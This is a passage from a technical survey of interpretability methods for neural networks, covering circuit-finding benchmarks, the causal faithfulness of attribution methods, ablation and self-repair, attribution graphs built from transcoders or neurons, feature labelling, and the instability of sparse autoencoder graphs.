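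Researchers have since improved on these results mostly by combining methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions were particularly effective. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), merged three gradient-based methods with one that learns which edges to remove, and reports the best overall CMD and CPR on the leaderboard. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ran RelP on the benchmark's Llama tasks, and RelP had the best CMD on three and the second best on the other two. These results are better evidence than the correlations for Qwen2-7B that RelP works in a larger model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) questions the scoring, testing whether a circuit score can rank the worse of two circuits of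 the same size above the better one.

The benchmark's other half tests whether a method can locate a concept, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The researcher copies the values of the selected features from a run on a second prompt into a run on the first, then checks whether the answer changes as it should if those features encode the concept. For Gemma-2 on the easy ARC questions, this succeeded 54 per cent of the time with sparse autoencoder features, 63 per cent with ordinary neurons, and 76 per cent with directions trained for the purpose, averaged over layers. A semantic dictionary built from sparse autoencoder features may be easier to read than one built from neurons, but these results give no reason to think it locates concepts better.

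### Three methods that agree about sparse autoencoder features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attribution methods that agree with one another also agree with the results of interventions. They ran sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 Small and extracted features with a sparse autoencoder, which had 32,768 features and was trained on the model's seventh layer. They then trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a review is positive. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network that used only 116 features. Finally, they used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score how much each feature contributed to a probe's prediction.

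To measure a feature's effect on GPT-2, Xie and Al-Moubayed strengthened it by an amount scaled to its usual activation and recorded the change in the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful". They also ablated features, but they tested these average scores against ablation for only 20 features, too few to detect a moderate relation. The table gives rank correlations for the neural-network probe over all 116 features, ignoring signs.

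| Method | With SHAP | With integrated gradients | With the measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | – | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 | – | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The two correlations of 0.28 were statistically significant, but the correlation of 0.20 was not. None of the methods reliably predicted whether strengthening a feature would make the output more positive or more negative. For the linear probe, the three methods are mathematically identical, and their scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects and about zero with the direction of the effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that they identify the features that matter causally.

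The conclusion is logically right, but the experiment can't show that the methods are unfaithful, because the attributions explain the probe while the interventions measure GPT-2's output. Suppose two features $u$ and $v$ are always active together. The probe puts all its weight on $u$ and computes $2u$, while GPT-2 relies only on $v$. SHAP would correctly give $v$ a score of zero for the probe, and the intervention would correctly show that only $v$ matters to GPT-2, so the mismatch would come from the probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design deliberately, since the explanation is supposed to be about the language model. A poor match is therefore a good reason not to use a probe's attributions to explain GPT-2. To test the attribution methods themselves, one could compute integrated gradients and gradient times input for the "wonderful" minus "awful" difference without a probe.

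The way they average scores over sentences creates another problem. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is its weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is its mean activation in 2,000 sentences and $\mu_j$ is its mean in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from random parts of the same dataset, so the difference between the means is largely an accident of sampling. With a weight of 2 and means of 0.50 and 0.48, the score is 0.04. If another background sample had a mean of 0.52, the score would be −0.04. The sign is close to arbitrary, which probably explains why it didn't predict the direction of the effect. The probe's raw weights, which involve no such subtraction, predicted it with a correlation of 0.41.

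This also affects the paper's finding that scores for individual sentences predict direction better than averages do. Positive and negative scores for one feature nearly cancel in the average, so at least part of the advantage results from the averaging itself. Averaging the scores' absolute values would keep information about size, and comparing each sentence's score with the effect in that sentence would keep the sign.

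### Inserted and deleted words

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made pairs of sentences in which they knew what changed the sentiment. In 100 pairs they appended a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, and in another 100 they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They checked whether the attribution scores separated the features whose activations had changed from randomly chosen ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a changed feature ranks above a random one, so guessing gives 0.5.

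SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, barely better than guessing, although GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of the deletion pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed take this to mean that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. They suggest that a deletion may spread small changes over many features.

The position of the edit is another possible cause. The features come from the last token of the sentence, and the inserted clause is always at the end, next to that token, while the deleted word can be anywhere. The insertion also adds several words, while the deletion removes one. Running the insertion pairs in reverse, with the longer sentence as the original, would separate these explanations. The same features would change by the same amounts, so a lower score in reverse would show a real difference between presence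 and absence.

### Whether ablation should be the standard

The effect of an intervention, which these comparisons treat as the right answer, depends on the replacement value, as it does in the deletion tests on images. Suppose a component has an activation of 5 on the prompt, 4 on average and 5 on the second prompt, and the output rises by 2 for each unit of activation. Replacing the activation with zero lowers the output by 10, replacing it with the average lowers the output by 2, and patching from the second prompt changes nothing. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the three kinds of replacement as different doses of one intervention, where the data determine the dose.

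The choice between using activations from the second prompt and using averages can influence a comparison, as in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. For IOI in GPT-2, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 with activations from the second prompt and 0.29 with averages. But the benchmark tests circuits by inserting activations from the second prompt, which favours methods that do the same. On a model trained to contain a known circuit, where this test isn't used, averages identified the circuit's edges slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73.

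Other components can also compensate for a removed one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers knocked out an attention layer, another attention layer increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reported such self-repair after ablating single attention heads in several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

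Some of this compensation needs no backup component. Rushing and Nanda identify the final normalization layer as one cause. In a simplified version that divides a vector by its length, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Removing the 3 leaves (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1), so the second number rises from 0.8 to 1 although no component has added to it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that compensation in general comes from a fixed coefficient, not a reaction to damage. For example, if a later component always subtracts 0.6 times a head's output, and the head adds 3 to the logit, the component subtracts 1.8. Removing the head also removes this subtraction, so the later component seems to compensate by 1.8 even though its rule hasn't changed.

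In that example, the head's direct effect on the logit is 3 and its total effect is 1.2. An engineer who plans to delete the head needs the total effect, so activation patching is by definition the right standard. Ablation understates the direct effect, which is the relevant measure for someone who wants to know what the head contributed directly to the answer in the intact model. The direct effect is easy to compute, as Kramár and colleagues point out, but it can't replace the total effect because it is zero for every component that acts only through others. Displaying both numbers would show an engineer that the head contributes strongly to the answer but deleting it would remove less than half of that contribution.

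## Attribution graphs for language models and the labels on their features

Circuit-finding methods identify components that matter, but not what each one represents. An attribution graph adds that information for a single prompt. It is a diagram of learned features, each with a label, and its links show the features' estimated effects on one another and on the next token. It is the closest counterpart in language models to the 2018 display of icons and attributions, although it uses passages of text instead of synthesized icons.

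*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the kind of graph that these studies build on. The paper, which Olah co-wrote, repeats a version of the earlier claim that designers can swap the parts. The graph's features come from a large model trained for the purpose, but Ameisen and colleagues write that simpler learned features "or even MLP neurons" would also give useful insights. Other researchers have since tried different features, labels and links.

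### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built attribution graphs for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained network that takes an MLP's input and predicts its output using many features, only a few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder instead reconstructs a layer's activations from those same activations, so it shows what is present at one point but not how the MLP computed it.

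Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted MLP output at that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features' activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

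JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The largest transcoders have 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.

The predictions are imperfect, and the errors build up from layer to layer. When the largest transcoder replaced its MLPs, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

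They therefore make two more changes for each prompt they want to explain. They add the difference between each MLP's true and predicted output back in as a constant, called an error term. They also hold the attention weights and the divisors of the normalization layers at their values for that prompt. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence for the features, because even if a transcoder's features were all zero, the error terms would make up the whole difference.

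The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The link from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the rate at which $t$'s value before its threshold rises with $a_s$. This is activation times gradient again. Because everything between the two features is now linear, the links into a feature add up exactly to its value before the threshold. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature that promotes "Austin" might receive 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from a Texas feature, 0.9 from a feature for capitals, −0.2 from a feature for another city and 0.3 from error terms. Its value is then 2.5, and if its threshold is 1.2, its activation is also 2.5.

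Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and links with little influence on the output, whether direct or through other nodes. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, adapted the method to image generators and set out one way to calculate this influence. They divide the size of each link by the total size of all links into the same node, put the results in a matrix $Q$, and add up all paths:

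$$B = Q + Q^2 + Q^3 + \dots = (I - Q)^{-1} - I$$

The links into the Austin feature have a total size of 2.9, and the link from the Texas feature has a size of 1.5, so the Texas feature's share is 1.5 / 2.9 ≈ 0.52. If a Dallas feature supplies 80 per cent of the Texas feature's input, its influence on the Austin feature through the Texas feature is 0.8 × 0.52 ≈ 0.41.

With Anthropic's default settings, pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain. A researcher then labels each feature by hand, using the passages where it is most active, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. The researcher also merges features that play the same role. In a prompt about the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital"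 in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters here, so the researchers show the three as one node. They tried to automate this grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed.

Each graph covers one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for links that hold across prompts, using the fixed weight $V_{ij}$ with which feature $i$ acts on feature $j$ through the residual stream. Many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. To suppress them, the researchers multiply each weight by a measure of joint activity:

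$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

A weight of 5 between two features that never occur together becomes 0. The new ranking was easier to interpret, but it promoted many connections with tiny weights. It therefore depends heavily on how often features occur together, not only on how the model connects them.

### Testing the graphs in the original model

A graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. To check a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change features' activations in the original model and observe whether later features and the output respond as expected from the links. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size. When they reversed the sign of the features for a final 6, the last-digit path weakened and the paths for size stayed mostly intact. The model answered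 98 instead of 95, as if it had computed the last digit from 9 + 9. Reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although computing the last digit from 6 + 6 would give 92. Overall, the researchers describe their results as generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

They also hold attention fixed during these tests, so the tests can't reveal features that act by changing where the model attends. The word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and the researchers suspect it works through attention. For each group of features in that example, they also chose the range of layers where suppression affected the output most. This is a reasonable way to explore a hypothesis, but it doesn't show how often the links are right.

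Mazur and colleagues tested the links more systematically in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator. For each of 86 graphs, they ablated the 30 most influential features one at a time in the original model, recorded the change in each of the other 29, and compared these changes with the influences in $B$. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explain features of the image and 0.55 for those that explain features of the text prompt. Mazur and colleagues compare the 0.68 with the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues reported for a language model in a similar but not identical test. In two other image generators, the median correlations were 0.64 and 0.57, compared with 0.69 for image features in FLUX.1[schnell].

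The way $B$ is calculated could lower these correlations even if the links are exact. Suppose two features contribute 10 and 10 to one target, and 1 and 0.1 to another. Dividing by each target's total gives shares of 0.5, 0.5, 0.91 and 0.09. Even if ablation removed exactly these contributions, the rank correlation between the shares and the effects would be only 0.33. The sum also ignores signs, so a feature whose positive and negative paths cancel would have a large predicted influence but no effect. But the test covers only features that the graph ranks as influential, so it can't detect important ones that the graph leaves out.

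The error terms show how much of the computation the features do not describe. In graphs for the text prompt, features supplied 84 per cent of the target's value, not counting constants. In graphs for the image, features supplied 46 per cent and error terms 30 per cent. A reader who looked only at the labelled nodes in the image graphs would miss about half of what produced the target.

Mazur and colleagues also tested whether a graph helps someone choose what to change. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX often draws a red one. They suppressed a feature for red together with three others, and compared several ways of choosing those three. Choosing them from the graph gave the requested colour in 82.1 per cent of images, and choosing the features most often active together with the red feature gave it in 76.7 per cent. This difference was not statistically significant. Suppressing the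 features chosen from the graph destroyed the object in 13.8 per cent of images, compared with 21.7 per cent for the other method. The researchers had already found that these features worked on three of the eight prompts, which gives the graph an advantage.

The open tool *circuit-tracer* lets others build and test attribution graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as part of a fellowship at Anthropic. According to its PyPI page, it computes a graph from trained transcoders, displays the graph in the browser interface of the original papers, and lets users set features to chosen values to see how the output changes. Neuronpedia presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

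Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used the tool on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to output "an" before "accountant". The graphs contained features for "accountant" that were already active when the model was predicting the article. Ablating such features made "an" less likely where the models had correctly predicted it. Multiplying their activations by five made "an" more likely where the models had wrongly predicted "a", while multiplying those of randomly chosen features did not. The effects were much weaker when the tests were repeated with all other features frozen. This supports the pathway shown in the graph, in which the accountant features act partly through later features that promote "an".

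### Changing the features

A designer can build the graph from sparse autoencoder features, transcoder features or the model's own neurons.

| Features | What they describe | Separate training | Error terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one point | Yes | Yes |
| Transcoder | How an MLP turns its input into its output | Yes | Yes |
| MLP neurons | The MLP's own internal activations | No | No |

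Transcoders make it easier to trace effects through an MLP, apparently without losing accuracy. Mazur and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dunefsky and colleagues in which transcoders for language models performed at least as well as sparse autoencoders. Mazur and colleagues also trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders of the same design at three layers of FLUX, separately for image and text. With similar numbers of active features, the transcoders' reconstruction error was about the same or slightly lower. However, the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data showed that reconstruction error is a limited test.

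*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenges the belief that neurons need replacing. It compares neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, on prompts such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" and not "is". For each kind of feature, it keeps only those with the highest attributions, sets each of the others to its average, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right verb remains. It also ablates the selected features to check that the preference disappears.

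Earlier comparisons had used an MLP's outputs, where the contributions of many neurons are mixed together. Using the neurons' activations before this mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients as the attribution method, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. With RelP, the gap closed, and about 200 neurons reproduced the preference almost completely. Whether sparse autoencoders gave smaller circuits than neurons therefore depended on the attribution method.

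The study doesn't compare neurons with cross-layer transcoders on this task. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two by how often the model still gave the same output, and the transcoder did better. But their neuron baseline set weakly active neurons to zero, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that they should have chosen the neurons by attribution instead.

A small circuit can also be hard to read. For the question about Dallas, a graph of Llama's neurons contained 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the steps that Anthropic had found in its own model. The match is weak evidence, because they chose the neurons by their descriptions and knew which steps to look for. The interventions are more convincing. Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group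 except the one labelled "State", and suppressing the Texas group led the model to name capitals of other states.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the manual selection. Its program groups neurons that respond to the same words in the prompt and have similar effects on the next token, and a language model then writes the labels. On the Dallas question, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent before any ablation. Ablating the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7 per cent, and ablating the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer. Ablating most other groups had little effect on the top answers. A graph of plain neurons can therefore contain readable groups with the expected effects. The program has not been tested in the same way on transcoder features, so it is unclear whether neurons or transcoder features would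 give the better graph.

### Changing the labels

The tokens that a feature directly promotes give some idea of its effect on the output, which dataset examples don't show. The tokens and the examples can suggest different labels, and Hanna and Ameisen accepted either as evidence that a feature represented a planned word. In Spanish sentences where the model had to choose between "el" and "la", the features for the planned noun responded to the English word for it. Dataset examples alone would suggest that these features were for English text, although they were active while the model was writing Spanish.

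Both kinds of evidence can also miss long-range effects. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens account well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers of Llama. In the lowest layer, the neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time. A short excerpt around the point of highest activation can therefore leave out the words that caused the activation, and a list of directly promoted tokens leaves out effects that pass through later components.

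*ADAG* labels each group of neurons using two sets of attributions. One set shows how much each word in the prompt contributed to the group's activation, and the other shows how much the group contributed to each likely next token. A language model describes each set, and another model predicts the attribution values from the description. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

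Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with those of a human expert who had the same information. The table gives average scores for eight groups from the Dallas circuit.

| What the label describes | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The words that activate the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| The group's effect on the next token | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The comparison favours the language model because it wrote 20 descriptions for each group and kept the one with the highest score. The averages also hide large differences. For example, the expert scored 0.67 and the model 0.44 on the words that activate the group "say Austin". Ameisen and colleagues had generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, but they gave no scores and studied different features.

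A high score has limited meaning, since Heap and colleagues obtained similar scores for features of randomized language models. Another experiment by Arora and colleagues better tests whether labels predict what groups of neurons do. They used a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give harmful medical advice and changed one group at a time. The table gives the percentage of 50 answers that were harmful after each change. When they changed nothing, 28 per cent were harmful.

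| Automatic label | Group ablated | Group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88 | 20 |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12 | 90 |
| urgent medication reminders | 0 | 52 |
| medication safety deflection | 0 | 38 |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56 | 38 |

The first label is a good guide, because removing a safety redirect should produce more harmful answers. The last two are misleading, because removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful answers, while removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled their number. One possible reason is that the labels are based on each group's effect on the first token of the answer, which may differ from its effect on the whole answer. Someone relying on the labels to make the model safer could have removed the wrong group.

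An optimized text input, the equivalent of a synthesized icon, is another kind of label that is harder to judge. It could help separate what activates a feature from what merely occurs alongside it. But text consists of separate tokens, so a program can't improve it in tiny steps as it can an image. The program has to search for replacement tokens, and the result may not be readable.

Researchers have also trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words. Arora and colleagues mention one example, the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, as an alternative to their own approach. Each description applies to the activations on one input, while a feature's label is supposed to hold across inputs. The describing model might also base a plausible description on whatever it can infer about the prompt, so a fair test would compare it with a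 model given only the prompt. A limited search found no study that scores either optimized text or these descriptions against the other kinds of label.

### Links that ignore the selection of features

The links into a feature add up to its value before the threshold is applied, but removing one link can change the feature's activation by much more than that link's value. In the Dallas example, removing the Texas feature's contribution of 1.5 lowers the Austin feature's value from 2.5 to 1.0. This is below the threshold of 1.2, so the activation falls from 2.5 to zero. The graph also leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt, even if removing another feature would switch them on.

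In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how much this matters for TopK sparse autoencoders, which score every feature, keep the $k$ highest positive scores, and set the rest to zero. Li defines a feature's margin as the distance its score must move before the selection changes.

Suppose $k = 2$ and three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. The autoencoder selects the first two, so the activations are 5, 3 and 0. If ablating a feature in the previous layer changes the scores to 4.5, 2.8 and 3, the third feature replaces the second, and the activations become 4.5, 0 and 3. The third feature's score rises by only 0.1, but its activation rises by 3. The usual graph keeps the original selection and predicts 4.5, 2.8 and 0.

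In Li's notation, $p$ is the list of scores, $z$ the list of activations and $\widehat{\Delta p}$ the change in the scores that the links predict. The usual graph and Li's alternative, the margin graph, predict

$$\hat{z}_{\text{usual}} = z + m \odot \widehat{\Delta p}, \qquad \hat{z}_{\text{margin}} = \text{TopK}\big(p + \widehat{\Delta p}\big)$$

where $m$ is 1 for the features selected before the change and 0 for the others. The margin graph uses the same links but selects again at the end. In the example its prediction is exact, while the usual graph's error is 96 per cent of the size of the true change.

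Li tested five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, each pair covering two successive layers of a small Pythia model. In 74 to 89 per cent of cases, ablating one feature changed which features the next autoencoder selected. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted on average for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared size of the change in activations. The next table gives the median prediction error after ablating one feature, as a fraction of the size of the true change. A graph that predicted no change would have an error of 1.

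| Pair of autoencoders | Usual graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Trained by Li, Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.842 | 0.050 |
| ReLU instead of TopK, Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The problem comes mainly from the TopK rule. In the ReLU pair, every feature with a positive score is active, so a feature that switches on starts close to zero instead of jumping to the cutoff. The JumpReLU features in Anthropic's transcoders jump at their thresholds, but one feature switching on doesn't force another off. Li didn't measure the errors for such transcoders. The problem was also smaller when Li reduced a feature's activation by a tenth instead of removing it. The selection changed in only 19 to 25 per cent of cases, and the errors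 on the first pair were 0.017 and 0.010.

Estimating the scores better and selecting again address different errors, and Li found that combining them works well. Integrated gradients with a new selection at the end was almost exact on Li's own autoencoders. The margin graph is less reliable when several features change at once. Its error after 16 features were ablated on the first pair was 0.670, slightly worse than the usual graph's 0.631.

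Selecting again with the margin graph was also slower than rerunning the affected part of the model, which gives the exact answer. For 48 changes at one position, selecting again took 10.3 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while rerunning took 2.93 milliseconds. Li recommends rerunning the model to anyone who needs only the new activations.

### Why better activations gave worse predictions of the output

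Li then used each graph's predicted activations to predict how ablating a feature would affect the model's choice between a singular and a plural verb. For each of 4,893 test cases on the first pair, Li wrote the predicted activations into the model, ran the rest of the model, and compared the resulting change in the difference between the two verbs' logits with the change that ablation actually caused. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the usual graph. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237, so the margin graph did worse than that, even though its predicted activations were more accurate than the usual graph's.

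The explanation lies in the reconstruction error, which is the part of the layer's activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The activations equal the sum of the selected features plus this error. Suppose one feature with an activation of 3 leaves the selection, another with an activation of 3 enters, and their directions are at right angles. The sum of features then changes by $\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.2$. If the model's real activations have hardly moved, the reconstruction error must change by almost the same amount in the opposite direction.

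Li's test kept the old reconstruction error, so the error did not change to offset the exchange of features. In the five public pairs, the features entering and leaving produced a median change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the layer's activations. The usual graph leaves out both the exchange of features and the matching change in the error, and these two omissions largely offset each other. The margin graph corrects only one of them. Even perfectly predicted activations would have the same fault if the reconstruction error stayed fixed.

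This matters for attribution graphs in general because their error terms are constants with no incoming links. A user who imagines removing a feature also assumes that the downstream errors will stay the same. Li's result covers one task and one pair of autoencoders in a small model, so it can't be used to estimate the damage in larger graphs.

The same fault grows when a prediction passes through more than one layer. Li predicted the activations two layers later by first calculating the change in the middle layer's features. The error was 0.884 with the usual graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. It fell to 0.053 when Li followed the gradient through both layers without stopping at the middle features. Multiplying the links along a path of several labelled features can be a poor way to predict an effect, even though the path may be easy to read.

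### Graphs from two training runs

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders start from random weights, so two training runs for the same language model can produce different features. Li trained pairs of autoencoders from six different starting points on the same two layers of Pythia-70M, and tested whether the graph from one run could be reconstructed from another's. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\sum \|A - \hat{A}\|^2}{\sum \|A\|^2}$$

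where $A$ contains the true links at each position and $\hat{A}$ the reconstructed ones. An exact reconstruction scores 1.

Pairing each feature with at most one counterpart in the other run gave a score of only 0.22, so the runs had not simply learned the same features in a different order. Writing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other run raised the score to 0.57 for the whole graph and to 0.85 for the links between the features the first run had selected.

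The last score fell to 0.47 when Li used only the features that the other run had also selected. For example, if a feature in one run corresponds to 0.8 times one feature plus 0.6 times another in the second run, and each of those has a link of 5 to the same target, the reconstructed link is 4 + 3 = 7. If the second of the two features is just below the selection cutoff, its share is lost and the link becomes 4. Adding back the 10 per cent of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73 per cent of the loss, while adding back a random 10 per cent recovered 11 per cent.

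Two runs can therefore contain much the same information about the model but display different graphs, because a feature selected in one run may fall just below the cutoff in the other. Changing only the order of the training data caused nearly as large a loss. An interface could show the features just below the cutoff in a lighter colour, so that users can see which ones were nearly included. Using plain neurons avoids this source of variation, because they are part of the language model itself and need no separate training.
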